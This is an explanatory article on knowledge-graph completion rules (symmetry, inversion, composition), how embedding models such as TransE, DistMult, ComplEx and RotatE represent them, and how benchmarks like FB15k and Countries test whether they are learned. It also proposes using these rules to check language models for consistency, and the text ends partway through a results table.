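# Symmetry, inversion and composition: using rules from knowledge-graph completion to test the consistency of language models

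## What are symmetry, inversion and composition in a knowledge graph?

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, as "capital of" links Paris to France. Such databases lack many facts, and a branch of machine learning uses regularities in the links to predict the missing ones. If A borders B, then B borders A (symmetry). If A is the parent of B, then B is the child of A (inversion). The parent of a parent is a grandparent (composition). Each regularity can also serve as a check on a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. If a model answers yes when asked whether Peru borders Chile and no when asked whether Chile borders Peru, we can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing whether the countries share a border.

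### Triples and the completion task

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples. Each triple consists of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, in that order, such as (Paris, capital of, France). An entity can be a person, a place, a film or a word. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (Nickel, Murphy and colleagues, 2015) breaks one sentence about the actor Leonard Nimoy into five triples, including (LeonardNimoy, played, Spock) and (Spock, characterIn, StarTrek). The triples form a graph in the mathematical sense, with each entity as a point and each triple as an arrow from head to tail, labelled with the relation.

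Much of the research uses Freebase, Wikidata or WordNet. Freebase was a general collection of facts. Nickel and colleagues report that it held about 40 million entities and 637 million facts. Google announced in late 2014 that it would close Freebase in favour of Wikidata, but researchers still test their systems on extracts from Freebase. Volunteers edit Wikidata, which held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. WordNet is a dictionary in graph form that links words by meaning. For example, it links "dog" to its hypernym, or more general term, "animal".

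*BoxE* (Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues, 2020) defines knowledge-graph completion as the task of accurately predicting new facts from the facts already in the graph. A typical query leaves one place in a triple blank, and the system ranks the entities that might fill it. The gaps are large. According to Nickel and colleagues, 71% of the people in Freebase had no recorded place of birth, although the database's schema made that field mandatory.

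Take a graph of four triples about one family:

- (Ruth, married to, Omar)
- (Ruth, parent of, Lena)
- (Lena, parent of, Tom)
- (Lena, sibling of, Karl)

A reader can infer from this list that Omar is married to Ruth, Lena is a child of Ruth, and Ruth is a grandparent of Tom, although no triple records these facts. A completion system should rank all three above a triple such as (Tom, parent of, Ruth).

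### The definitions

*RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a widely used paper on embedding models, gives the usual formal definitions. Embedding models are completion systems that represent entities and relations as lists of numbers and score triples with a formula. In the definitions, r(x, y) stands for the triple (x, r, y), ⇒ means "implies", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and each formula must hold for all entities x, y and z.

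| Rule | Formula | In the family |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | r(x, y) ⇒ r(y, x) | Ruth is married to Omar, so Omar is married to Ruth |
| Asymmetry | r(x, y) ⇒ ¬r(y, x) | Ruth is a parent of Lena, so Lena is not a parent of Ruth |
| Inversion | r₂(x, y) ⇒ r₁(y, x) | Ruth is a parent of Lena, so Lena is a child of Ruth |
| Composition | r₂(x, y) ∧ r₃(y, z) ⇒ r₁(x, z) | Ruth is a parent of Lena and Lena of Tom, so Ruth is a grandparent of Tom |

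Each rule has its premise or premises to the left of the arrow and its conclusion to the right. A symmetric relation that holds from one entity to another always holds in the reverse direction too, while an asymmetric relation never does. Inversion restates a fact by swapping the two entities and using a different relation name. Composition combines two facts to infer a third. Symmetry is in effect the special case of inversion in which a relation is its own inverse.

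Many relations are neither symmetric nor asymmetric. If Karl admires Tom, Tom may or may not admire Karl. So when a relation is not symmetric, the reverse of a true statement may still be true.

Composition requires a shared entity, which is Lena in the example, and the order of the two relations matters. *STaR* (Li and Yang, 2022) also uses a family example, in which my wife's son is not my son's wife. Both phrases combine a marriage and a parenthood, but in the opposite order, so they refer to different people.

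A relation is transitive if composing it with itself gives the same relation. *Rot-Pro* (2021) defines a relation r as transitive if (e₁, r, e₃) holds whenever (e₁, r, e₂) and (e₂, r, e₃) do. "Ancestor of" and "located in" are transitive, but "parent of" is not, since composing it with itself gives "grandparent of". In a chain of m entities, a transitive relation holds between m(m − 1)/2 pairs. A line of descent of ten people therefore needs only nine stored links, from each person to the next, and these imply another 36.

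*Group Representation Theory for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Cai, 2019) gives "sibling of" as an example of a transitive relation, one that composes with itself. This is nearly right, but the rule also needs to require that x and z differ. Otherwise, if Lena is a sibling of Karl and Karl is a sibling of Lena, the rule makes Lena her own sibling. Any relation that is both symmetric and transitive will likewise link x to itself unless the rule includes this condition.

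Other rules in this family include hierarchy, r₁(x, y) ⇒ r₂(x, y), which Cai calls a subrelation. For example, if x is the father of y, then x is also a parent of y. In intersection, a third relation follows from two others between the same pair of entities. If Lena is a sibling of Karl and is older than Karl, she is his older sibling. Abboud and colleagues list both rules alongside those in the table, and add mutual exclusion, where two relations can never both hold between the same two entities in the same order.

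### Two points of usage

Sun and colleagues call the second rule in the table "antisymmetry", as most embedding papers do, but its formula defines what mathematicians call asymmetry. In mathematics, an antisymmetric relation can hold in both directions only if the two entities are the same: r(x, y) ∧ r(y, x) ⇒ x = y. "Less than or equal to" is antisymmetric but not asymmetric, because 5 ≤ 5 and an asymmetric relation can never link an entity to itself. Putting x in both places of the table's formula gives r(x, x) ⇒ ¬r(x, x), which is true only if r(x, x) is false. Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), who approach the subject from formal logic, say "asymmetry" in *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, while Zeng, Wang and Zhu (2026) keep "anti-symmetry" for the same rule in *CORE*. For "parent of", the distinction doesn't matter in practice, since nobody is their own parent.

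The disagreement over inversion matters more in practice. Sun and colleagues define it as a one-way implication, and so does *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model* (2025). Abboud and colleagues, Bourgaux and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues define it as an equivalence, r₁(x, y) ⇔ r₂(y, x), so each statement implies the other.

The same answers can give different violation counts, depending on how the inversion rule is defined. Suppose someone asks a language model about 100 pairs of people, with separate questions for the "parent of" and "child of" statements. The model accepts both statements for 80 pairs, only "parent of" for 15, and only "child of" for 5. The rule that "parent of" implies "child of" has 95 accepted premises and 15 violations, a violation rate of about 16%. The reverse rule has 85 accepted premises and 5 violations, a rate of about 6%. The equivalence,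 which requires both rules to hold, counts all 20 disagreements as violations.

The equivalence is not always the right choice either. Under the one-way definition, "child of" is an inverse of "mother of", because anyone whose mother is Ruth is a child of Ruth. The reverse implication fails, because a child of Omar, who is a father, does not have Omar as a mother. A test that treated the two relations as equivalent would penalise a model for correctly denying that Omar is the child's mother. The implication does hold in both directions for "parent of" and "child of", so a tester has to check each pair of relations separately.

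A rule stated "for all" entities can have exceptions. Sun and colleagues illustrate composition with the rule that my mother's husband is my father, which is false in any family with a stepfather. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, distinguish a rule from its instances, in which particular entities are filled in, and call a rule local if only some of its instances are correct. One of their local rules, from a Freebase extract, joins "written by", "acted in" and "prequel". It implies that if a person wrote one film and acted in another, one of the two films is a prequel of the other, which is only sometimes true. Their example of a universal rule infers a person's nationality from their birthplace and the country it lies in. Many instances in the graph support it, but people do acquire other nationalities, so even this rule describes only a strong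 tendency.

### Unknown is not false

The family graph contains no triple that makes Omar a parent of Lena. He may be her father or her stepfather. The closed-world assumption treats anything missing from the graph as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database, which lists every employee, but in the family graph it implies that Karl, who appears only as Lena's sibling, has no parents.

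*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the closed-world and open-world assumptions with a sample database that lists Marie Curie's Polish citizenship but omits her Russian and French citizenships. If asked whether she was an Australian citizen, a system using the closed-world assumption would answer "no", while one using the open-world assumption would answer "unknown". The "no" is correct for Australia, but the same reasoning gives a wrong answer for France. Most web-scale graphs use the open-world assumption, but its drawback is that a collection of purely positive facts never yields a "no".

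Asymmetry is one way to establish that a triple is false. Since Ruth is a parent of Lena, the triple (Lena, parent of, Ruth) must be false. This follows from a stored fact and a rule, even if the graph is incomplete. Embedding models are usually trained on weaker evidence. *Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual convention, which is to replace the head or tail of a stored triple with a random entity and treat the result as false if the graph does not contain it. If Omar replaces Ruth in (Ruth, parent of, Lena), the triple treated as false may well be true.

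The distinction also affects the definitions. *Geometric Structural Knowledge Graph Foundation Model* defines its rules by which triples appear in the graph, while other papers define them by which facts hold. Taken literally, the first approach makes "married to" not just non-symmetric but asymmetric in the family graph, because (Omar, married to, Ruth) is absent. When a graph is known to be incomplete, it makes sense to treat a missing conclusion as a gap to fill and to count a violation only if the conclusion is rejected.

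### Language models, consistency and accuracy

We can ask a language model whether a conclusion is true, and its answer can be no. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually by estimating what comes next from the words so far. BERT, a Google model from 2018, instead learned to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. Cao and colleagues credit the LAMA project as the first to use a knowledge graph to probe what BERT had learned. LAMA turned triples into sentences with a blank where the model had to supply the missing entity.

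A language model stores the facts it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a list of triples that anyone can inspect. This is in-weights knowledge. Facts that a user puts in the prompt, for instance by writing "Ruth is Lena's mother" above the question, are in-context knowledge. When a model gets a conclusion wrong in a test of in-weights knowledge, it may never have learned the premise, so the tester has to ask about the premise as well. In a test of in-context knowledge, the premise is in the prompt, and if the names are invented, the conclusion cannot have appeared in the training data.

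A model is consistent under a rule when its own answers agree with each other under that rule, and accurate when its answers agree with the facts. Suppose a model gives these answers about the family: Lena is a parent of Ruth, Ruth is a child of Lena, and Ruth is not a parent of Lena. The answers satisfy inversion and asymmetry, but all three are wrong, because Ruth is Lena's parent. If the model reverses every parent and child in this way, checks based on these two rules won't detect the error.

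Logicians make the same distinction for databases. Bourgaux and colleagues call a knowledge base consistent if everything in it could be true together, while Razniewski and colleagues call one correct if everything in it is true of the real world.

A model can also score well on consistency by giving the same answer to every question. If it always answers "no", it never accepts a rule's premise, so it never violates a rule. If it always answers "yes", it satisfies symmetry, inversion and composition, and violates only asymmetry.

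Inconsistency is more informative, at least for a rule without exceptions. If a model's answers break such a rule, at least one of them must be wrong. The tester can detect this error without an answer key, but can't tell which answer is wrong. If the rule has exceptions, answers that break it may all be true. For example, a model may be right to accept that Ruth is Lena's mother and that Omar is Ruth's husband, but deny that Omar is Lena's father.

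## How do embedding models represent these rules?

An embedding model's lists of numbers are called vectors, and its formula is called a scoring function. The function combines a triple's three vectors into a single score, with higher scores for more plausible triples. Cao and colleagues describe training as adjusting the vectors to raise the scores of triples in the graph and lower those of corrupted triples, which are copies with one entity replaced by a random one.

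The arithmetic of an embedding model's scoring function determines which rules the model can represent, without anyone programming the rules in. A few lines of algebra show which rules each of the four best-known models can represent.

### TransE

Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced TransE in 2013. It represents each entity as a point and each relation as a step from one point to another. A triple with head h, relation r and tail t fits perfectly if h + r = t. Its score is −‖h + r − t‖, the negative of the distance between h + r and t, so a perfect fit gets the highest possible score, 0.

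Inversion and composition are easy to express this way. If "parent of" is the step r, "child of" is the step back, −r, and "grandparent of" is two steps in a row, 2r. Any nonzero step is asymmetric, because if r leads from Ruth to Lena, taking r again from Lena leads further away from Ruth.

TransE fails on symmetric relations. If r is symmetric, then h + r = t and t + r = h. Substituting the first into the second gives h + 2r = h, so r must be zero, and then h = t. Sun and colleagues point out that training therefore pushes the entities in a symmetric relation towards each other. Ruth and Omar end up at nearly the same point because they are married. Every symmetric relation also gets the zero vector, so the model can't distinguish "married to" from "sibling of".

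### DistMult and ComplEx

DistMult, from 2014, multiplies the numbers at each position of the three vectors and adds up the products, so the score is the sum of hᵢrᵢtᵢ over all positions i. Swapping h and t doesn't change the score, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. DistMult therefore handles the symmetry of "married to" correctly without having to learn it, but it also gives (Lena, parent of, Ruth) the same score as (Ruth, parent of, Lena). This is over-application, treating a relation as if it obeyed a rule that it doesn't obey, and it is built into the formula.

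This fault often stays hidden because the entity types rule out the reversed triple. Sun and colleagues give the example of (Obama, nationality, USA), which has the same DistMult score as (USA, nationality, Obama). Countries don't have nationalities, so the reversed triple can be rejected by type alone. When both entities are people, or both are words, their types can't rule out the reversal. Inversion fails for a related reason. DistMult could satisfy it by giving "child of" the same numbers as "parent of", but then every parent would also be a child of their own child.

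ComplEx, from 2016, repairs this with complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The conjugate of a + bi is a − bi. ComplEx multiplies h, r and the conjugate of t at each position, adds up the results and keeps only the real part, the part without i. To see how this separates the two directions, take a single position and suppose that h times the conjugate of t is p + qi. Swapping head and tail turns this into its conjugate, p − qi. If the relation is a + bi, the two scores are:

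- forward: ap − bq
- reverse: ap + bq

The a part of the relation contributes the same amount to the score in both directions, while the b part's contribution changes sign when the entities are swapped. A relation with b = 0 is therefore symmetric. If a = 0, swapping the entities flips the sign of the score, which suits "parent of". The conjugate, a − bi, represents the inverse relation because its score on the swapped entities equals the original score, ap − bq.

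Composition is harder because a high score doesn't determine the tail's position. Ordinary numbers are complex numbers with b = 0, so one example with ordinary numbers covers both models. Let the relation be (1, 1), x = (2, −1), y = (1, 1) and z = (−1, 2). The relation scores 1 from x to y and 1 from y to z, but −4 from x to z. Multiplying the relation by itself gives (1, 1) again, so the composed relation also scores −4 from x to z. If a positive score counts as acceptance, both premises are accepted but the conclusion is rejected.

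Xu and Li (2019), in *Relation Embedding with Dihedral Group in Knowledge Graph*, by contrast, credit both DistMult and ComplEx with composition when the order of the relations doesn't matter. They explicitly assume that composing two relations means multiplying their representations. The product always exists, but as the example shows, it may not give the conclusion a high score even when the premises have high scores. Sun and colleagues' "no" for ComplEx on composition is therefore the better guide for predicting facts.

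### RotatE

RotatE, Sun and colleagues' own model, keeps the complex numbers but, like TransE, uses the relation to move the head to the tail. We can draw a complex number as a point in a plane, and multiplying it by a complex number of length 1 rotates it about the origin. RotatE represents each relation as a list of these rotations, one for each position in the vector. A triple fits when the rotations take the head to the tail, and its score is again minus the distance between the rotated head and the tail.

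A model with only one position could put Ruth at 10 degrees on a circle of radius 1, Lena at 50 and Tom at 90. It could then represent "parent of" as a turn of 40 degrees, "child of" as a turn of −40 and "grandparent of" as a turn of 80.

| Triple | Head plus turn | Tail is at | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ruth, parent of, Lena) | 10 + 40 = 50 | 50 | 0 |
| (Lena, parent of, Tom) | 50 + 40 = 90 | 90 | 0 |
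| (Lena, child of, Ruth) | 50 − 40 = 10 | 10 | 0 |
| (Ruth, grandparent of, Tom) | 10 + 80 = 90 | 90 | 0 |
| (Lena, parent of, Ruth) | 50 + 40 = 90 | 10 | 80 |

The first four triples get the perfect score of 0. The last gets about −1.29, the negative of the straight-line distance between two points 80 degrees apart on the circle. The worst possible score on this circle is −2. The graph need not contain (Ruth, grandparent of, Tom) for this to work. Once the model has learned from other families that "grandparent of" is 80 degrees, the conclusion follows from the positions it gave Ruth and Tom to fit the premises.

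Applying a symmetric relation twice must bring an entity back to its starting point, so the relation's angle must be 180 degrees or 0. If it is 180, Omar sits at 190 degrees, directly opposite Ruth, and the couple no longer have to share a point as they did in TransE. Real models have hundreds of positions, each with its own angle. A symmetric relation can have an angle of 180 degrees at some positions and 0 at others, so two symmetric relations can have different vectors.

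Sun and colleagues summarise what the models can express:

| Model | Score of (h, r, t) | Symmetry | Asymmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | minus the distance from h + r to t | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DistMult | sum of h × r × t | yes | no | no | no |
| ComplEx | real part of the sum of h × r × conjugate of t | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RotatE | minus the distance from h turned by r to t | yes | yes | yes | yes |

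The full table also has rows for SE, a 2011 model that captures none of the four rules, and for a family of TransE variants that gain symmetry but lose inversion and composition.

### Where rotation goes wrong

RotatE's four yeses mean that the equations have a solution. For many ordinary relations the solution has consequences that nobody wants.

Applying a symmetric rotation twice always returns the starting entity. This works for marriage, since my spouse's spouse is me, but not for siblings. If Lena has a brother, Karl, and Karl has another sister, Mia, then applying "sibling of" twice to Lena must give Mia. It also gives Lena, so Lena and Mia get the same coordinates. Adding the triple that Lena is a sibling of Mia puts Karl at the same point too and reduces the rotation to zero. Borders have the same problem. Peru borders Chile and Chile borders Argentina, so a perfect fit would give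 Peru and Argentina the same coordinates, although they don't share a border.

Transitive relations are harder to represent. If "ancestor of" is a rotation by θ, then Ruth to Lena and Lena to Tom are each a rotation by θ. Ruth to Tom must then be 2θ, because the two steps add up, and also θ, because Ruth is Tom's ancestor. This is only possible if θ is zero, up to full turns. *Rot-Pro* derives this for RotatE and shows that TransE likewise needs a zero vector. In both models, every entity in the chain then has the same position. A zero rotation is also symmetric, so RotatE would make Tom an ancestor of Ruth too.

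*Rot-Pro* projects the entities onto a line before comparing them, so entities in one chain can have different coordinates as long as their projections match. But having the same projection is itself a symmetric relation. *HousE* (2022) makes this objection and concludes that relations that are both transitive and asymmetric, such as "ancestor of", remain an open problem for this approach.

A third difficulty is that a rotation sends each entity to exactly one place. If Ruth is a parent of both Lena and Karl, a perfect fit gives Lena and Karl the same coordinates. *SpaceE* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2022) counts 98% of the relations in FB15k-237, a widely used extract from Freebase, as linking several entities to one or one to several. The example above also fails if Omar is Lena's father, because "parent of" then has to turn both 10 degrees and 190 degrees into 50, which no single angle can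 do.

Trained models still work despite these problems because they don't need a perfect fit. A true triple only has to score higher than the false ones, so Lena and Karl can be on either side of the point where "parent of" leads. The newest models build this tolerance into the formula. *RelBall* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) draws a ball around each tail and gives a full score to any head that lands inside it. The tolerances then have to add up under composition, so if the vectors aren't rescaled, two relations with radii of 5 need a composed relation with a radius of at least 10.

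Composition causes another problem when a graph contains two composition rules with the same conclusion. For example, my child's son and my child's daughter are both my grandchildren. In RotatE, the angle for "has child" plus the angle for "has son" must equal the angle for "has grandchild", and so must the angle for "has child" plus the angle for "has daughter", so "has son" and "has daughter" must be the same rotation. Abboud and colleagues prove the general result for TransE and report the same limit for RotatE. They argue that testing a model on one rule at a time, as in the table above, overstates what the model can infer.

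One solution is to let the conclusion be broader than the composed relation. *ExpressivE* (2022) represents a relation as a region of space and captures a composition rule when the conclusion's region contains the one that the premises define. A large region for "has grandchild" can then contain smaller ones for sons and daughters. *Quaternion Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2019) argues more broadly against fixing composition as a sum or a product, since a single graph may contain several patterns. In its model, QuatE, the composed relation also depends on the entities, which makes composition more flexible but means that nobody can work out the composed relation from the two relations alone.

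### When the order matters

RotatE represents relations as turns, and the order of two turns doesn't affect where they end. Suppose "has mother" is a turn of 50 degrees and "has husband" a turn of 30. Ruth's mother's husband and her husband's mother are then both 80 degrees from Ruth, so RotatE gives her father and her mother-in-law the same coordinates. TransE has the same defect because it adds vectors, and the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

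Yang, Sha and Hong (2020) argue in *NagE* that a general model can't rely on operations like these, which are commutative. They say that for a model to handle any graph, each transformation for a relation must have an inverse, applying any two in a row must be equivalent to applying a third, and one must leave every entity unchanged. Grouping must not matter either, since the brother of my father's mother is my great-uncle whether we first combine "brother" with "mother" or "mother" with "father". These conditions define a mathematical group. *NagE* adds that the group should be non-commutative, since my mother's father is not my father's mother.

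The requirement that transformations have an inverse is disputable. A transformation with an inverse cannot send two heads to the same tail, yet most relations in FB15k-237 link several heads to one tail or one head to several tails. Yu and colleagues drop the requirement and use matrices, some of which have no inverse. Matrix multiplication also depends on order, so their model can still represent the two compositions differently.

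Reflections offer a simpler way to make order matter. Reflecting a point at 10 degrees in the horizontal axis moves it to −10 degrees, and turning it by 40 degrees then moves it to 30. In the opposite order, the turn moves it to 50 degrees and the reflection to −50. Xu and Li build their model, DihEdral, from the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. Their example is "parent of" and "spouse of", since a parent's spouse is a parent but a spouse's parent is a parent-in-law. At least one of the two relations has to be a reflection, because rotations in a plane give the same result in either order.

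Other models use rotations in three dimensions, which don't commute when their axes differ. For example, a quarter turn about the vertical axis points an east-facing arrow north, and a quarter turn about the east–west axis then points it up. In the reverse order, the first turn leaves the arrow pointing east and the second points it north. Rotate3D, the model that Liu and colleagues extend, represents these rotations with quaternions, numbers with one real and three imaginary parts for which i × j = k but j × i = −k. The model turns a head h into qhq⁻¹, where the quaternion q encodes the axis and the angle. Composing two relations means multiplying their quaternions in the right order, which distinguishes a wife's father from a father's wife. Two rotations about the same axis still commute, so the model can also represent pairs of relations whose order doesn't matter.

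Zhu and Shimodaira (2024), in *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding*, checked whether trained models use this freedom. They took three Freebase relations about awards, multiplied the first two in both orders and compared each product with the third. The order made almost no difference in a model built from two-dimensional rotations, but in the three-dimensional version one product was visibly closer to the third relation than the other. The two-dimensional model was still better at composition overall, so being able to represent order did not by itself make the composed relations more accurate.

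### Representing a rule and learning it

Abboud and colleagues give the usual definition, under which a model can capture a rule if some setting of its parameters satisfies that rule exactly without forcing other rules to hold. Training may not find that setting, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of facts may just memorise them.

Suppose a graph records each marriage once, with the husband as head. In RotatE, a turn of 40 degrees fits these triples as well as a half turn, which would make the relation symmetric. The corrupted triples don't favor the half turn either, because replacing one entity in a triple never produces its reverse. RotatE can therefore represent the symmetry of marriage, but training on this graph wouldn't lead it to do so, and with a turn of 40 degrees it would give every reversed marriage a poor score. DistMult would score the reversed marriages correctly, but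 only because it treats every relation as symmetric.

With better data, training does find the rules. Sun and colleagues trained RotatE with 500 positions on an extract from WordNet. The angles it learned for "similar to", a symmetric relation, were all close to 0 or 180 degrees. The angles for "hypernym" showed no such pattern, but adding them to those for its inverse, "hyponym", gave 0 or 360 degrees at each position. The extract contains many pairs of inverse relations, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from.

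Embeddings do not always fit the rules this closely. When Zhu and Shimodaira multiplied a film-genre relation by its inverse, most of the resulting values matched the expected "no change", but a cluster corresponded to a half turn. They attribute this deviation to other rules that involve the two relations.

Being able to represent a rule also doesn't reliably improve a model's predictions. *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns* (Jin, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models on FB15k-237 and found that TransE, which can't represent symmetry, predicted triples of symmetric relations better than five of the six models that can. Composition was the only rule for which the models that can represent it did clearly better as a group. On a WordNet extract, though, TransE was far behind on symmetric relations, as its algebra implies. The study also sorted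 test triples by their relation, so a triple counted as symmetric even if its reverse was missing from the training data. A model can predict many such triples without using symmetry.

### What a language model lacks

In all these models, a researcher knows before training which numbers stand for "married to". In RotatE these numbers are angles, so the researcher can check symmetry for every couple at once by looking up whether each angle is 0 or 180 degrees.

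A language model has no such entry for a relation. Nobody knows in advance which of its weights, if any, represent the relation, although researchers have recovered approximate matrices for some relations by fitting them to trained models. Cao and colleagues call language models black boxes, whose predictions are hard to explain. Testers also have no formula from which to prove that a language model must treat a relation as symmetric, or that it can't. They have to ask the model whether Ruth is married to Omar, ask separately whether Omar is married to Ruth, and repeat this for enough couples to estimate how often the answers disagree.

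## How do researchers test whether a completion system has learned a rule?

Researchers have to test a trained system on triples that were not in its training data to find out which rules it has learned, and not just which ones it can represent. The usual benchmarks are a poor test of this because they measure how well a system fills gaps in a graph, and a system can fill many gaps with the wrong rule or no rule.

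### The standard benchmark

Researchers usually take an extract from a large graph and split its triples at random into a training set, a small validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. For each test triple, they hide one entity, such as the tail of (Ruth, parent of, Karl), and have the system rank every entity in the graph as a candidate for the blank. Corrupted triples, which have a wrong entity in the blank, serve as negatives (false examples). But Lena is also a child of Ruth, so ranking her above Karl is not a mistake. The usual "filtered" ranking therefore removes all other known correct answers before ranking Karl.

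Two scores summarise the ranks. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. Hits at k is the share of queries whose right answer ranks in the top k. If a system ranks the right answer 1st, 2nd and 10th on three queries, its MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10)/3, or about 0.53. Its hits at 1, 3 and 10 are 33%, 67% and 100%.

### The leak in FB15k

FB15k, an extract from Freebase with 1,345 relations, was a standard benchmark for years. Many of its relations state the same facts as another relation, often in reverse. Sun and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Kristina Toutanova and Danqi Chen that almost 81% of the test triples could be inferred from a training triple directly linking the same two entities. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020) counted only exact reversals and still found them for 70.3% of the test set. In WN18,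 the matching extract from WordNet, 4,658 of the 5,000 test triples had their reverse in the training set.

*Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2017) gives the example of (feline, hyponym, cat), which a system can infer from (cat, hypernym, feline) once it has learned that the two relations are inverses. To measure the effect of such inverses, the paper introduced a system that used only this kind of rule. It looked for pairs of relations whose triples often mirrored each other, answered each query from the mirrored triple, and guessed if there was none. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) reports that this system achieved state-of-the-art results on both benchmarks. A similar rule in *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* ranked the right entity first for 96.4% of WN18 queries, compared with 94.4% for RotatE.

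Toutanova and Chen responded with FB15k-237, which keeps 237 of FB15k's relations and drops the inverses. WN18RR, the equivalent for WordNet, keeps 11 of 18 relations. RotatE's hits at 1 falls from 74.6% on FB15k to 24.1% on FB15k-237, and from 94.4% on WN18 to 42.8% on WN18RR. WN18RR still has a smaller flaw. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* notes that 212 entities in its test set never occur in training, so models cannot learn to predict about 6.7% of the test triples.

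Whether the reversed triples are a fault depends on what the benchmark is for. Testing whether a system has learned inversion requires test triples whose reverses are in the training set. FB15k had plenty of these, but it mixed them with other triples, so a system that had learned one shallow rule could seem to know the graph broadly. FB15k-237 and WN18RR leave out the inverse relations, so they are of little use for testing inversion. Sun and colleagues list symmetry, asymmetry and composition as the main patterns left in these two datasets.

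### Countries, an early test of composition

The Countries benchmark, from 2015, was designed to test composition. It has 244 countries, 23 subregions, 5 regions and only two relations, "neighbour of" and "located in". Each query asks which region a country is in, and three tasks require increasingly long chains of premises. In the second task, the system has to use the rule that a country lies in the same region as its neighbour. In the third, it has to go from the country to a neighbour, then to the neighbour's subregion, and then to the region.

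Sun and colleagues report that RotatE scored 0.95 on the third task, where 1 is perfect, against 0.52 for DistMult and 0.43 for ComplEx. This fits the algebra, since RotatE is the only one of the three that can represent composition. But when they retrained ComplEx with RotatE's training method and scored it with a more lenient measure, it reached 0.88, against 0.95 for RotatE and 0.96 for TransE. The size of the gap therefore depends on the training method and the measure as well as the formula.

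The neighbour rule isn't always true. Egypt borders Israel, but Egypt is in Africa and Israel is in Asia. The Countries benchmark has no negative examples designed to catch a system that applies the rule too widely.

### Every parent is a mother

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, explain why randomly splitting a graph's facts into training and test sets is a poor way to test rules. Suppose a graph contains the facts that Ruth is a parent of Lena, Lena is a parent of Tom, and Ruth is a grandparent of Tom. A random split may put the third fact in the test set along with one of the first two, so the system can't use the composition rule because a premise is missing. Or it may put only one of the parent facts in the test set, which the rule can't predict because it only predicts grandparents.

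Some researchers set two requirements for a rule benchmark. First, the training set must contain complete examples of the rule, with both premises and conclusion, as well as the premises of every true triple in the test set. Second, the negative examples in both training and testing must include cases that a broader, mistaken rule would accept.

In their example, the true rule is that if x is a parent of y and x gave birth to y, then x is the mother of y. A system might instead learn the mistaken rule that if x is a parent of y, then x is the mother of y. The mistaken rule gets every true test triple right, because every mother is a parent.

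Random negatives don't reveal the mistake either. Replacing Ruth in (Ruth, mother of, Lena) with a random entity, such as Peru, gives a triple that doesn't satisfy the mistaken rule, because Peru is not a parent of Lena. If Omar is Lena's father, (Omar, mother of, Lena) would expose the error, but he is one of 14,541 entities in a graph the size of FB15k-237. A thousand random negatives would probably not include one in which the child's father replaces the mother. A ranking of all entities does include Omar, but he can lower Ruth's rank by only one place, so hits at 10 would still be perfect.

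Liu and colleagues find that earlier rule benchmarks fall short of their requirements. Countries meets the first but relies on random negatives. They say that InferWiki, a larger 2021 benchmark whose rules a program extracted from Wikidata, meets neither. It puts the premises in the training set and all the conclusions in the test set, so the training set contains no complete example of a rule. Its negatives are random corruptions that human annotators filtered for plausibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning with Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) credits the InferWiki study with finding that embedding models are good at such inferences. But if the training set contains no complete examples, a high score can't show that the models learned the rules from examples.

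### Building a benchmark around a rule

Liu and colleagues build their benchmarks from rule templates, such as r(x, y) ⇒ r(y, x) for symmetry. They fill each template with relations from the graph and keep the rules whose premises occur most often. If the conclusion uses a relation that isn't in the premises, they choose that relation at random. This can produce nonsense, such as a rule that whoever speaks a language is located in it. They accept this because they want to know whether a system can learn rules of a given form, whatever the rules are about.

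Next they apply the rules to the graph and collect the conclusions that it doesn't contain. For symmetry on Freebase, they used 50 rules with 200 new conclusions each. They put 8,000 of these 10,000 triples in the training set, 1,000 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set. They also put all 310,116 original triples in the training set, so it contains the premises of each test conclusion.

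The last step adds one negative for each true triple. One method replaces an entity in the true triple with another that occurs elsewhere in the same position of the same relation, so another mother might replace Ruth, but Peru could not. For rules with several premises, a stricter method deletes one or more premises, applies the shortened rule to the graph and uses its wrong conclusions as negatives. If we delete "gave birth to" from the rule about mothers, the shortened rule yields every father in the graph.

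### What the systems learned

Liu and colleagues tested eight systems. Four were embedding models described earlier. The others were BoxE, another embedding model; R-GCN, a neural network that computes a representation of each entity from its neighbours in the graph; and AnyBURL and RuleN, which search the graph for recurring patterns and write them out as rules. The table gives their results on Freebase as AUC, the probability that a system scores a random true test triple above a random negative (50% for guessing).

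| System | Symmetry | Inversion | Hierarchy | Composition | Intersection | Triangle | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 47.0 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 91.7 | 77.9 |
| DistMult | 97.5 | 83.2 | 80.5 | 70.4 | 85.7 | 81.2 | 77.6 |
| ComplEx | 73.0 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 68.6 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 64.2 |
| RotatE | 86.8 | 91.4 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 89.3 | 93.1 | 83.4 |
| BoxE | 92.8 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 90.1 | 85.3 | 82.7 | 77.5 |
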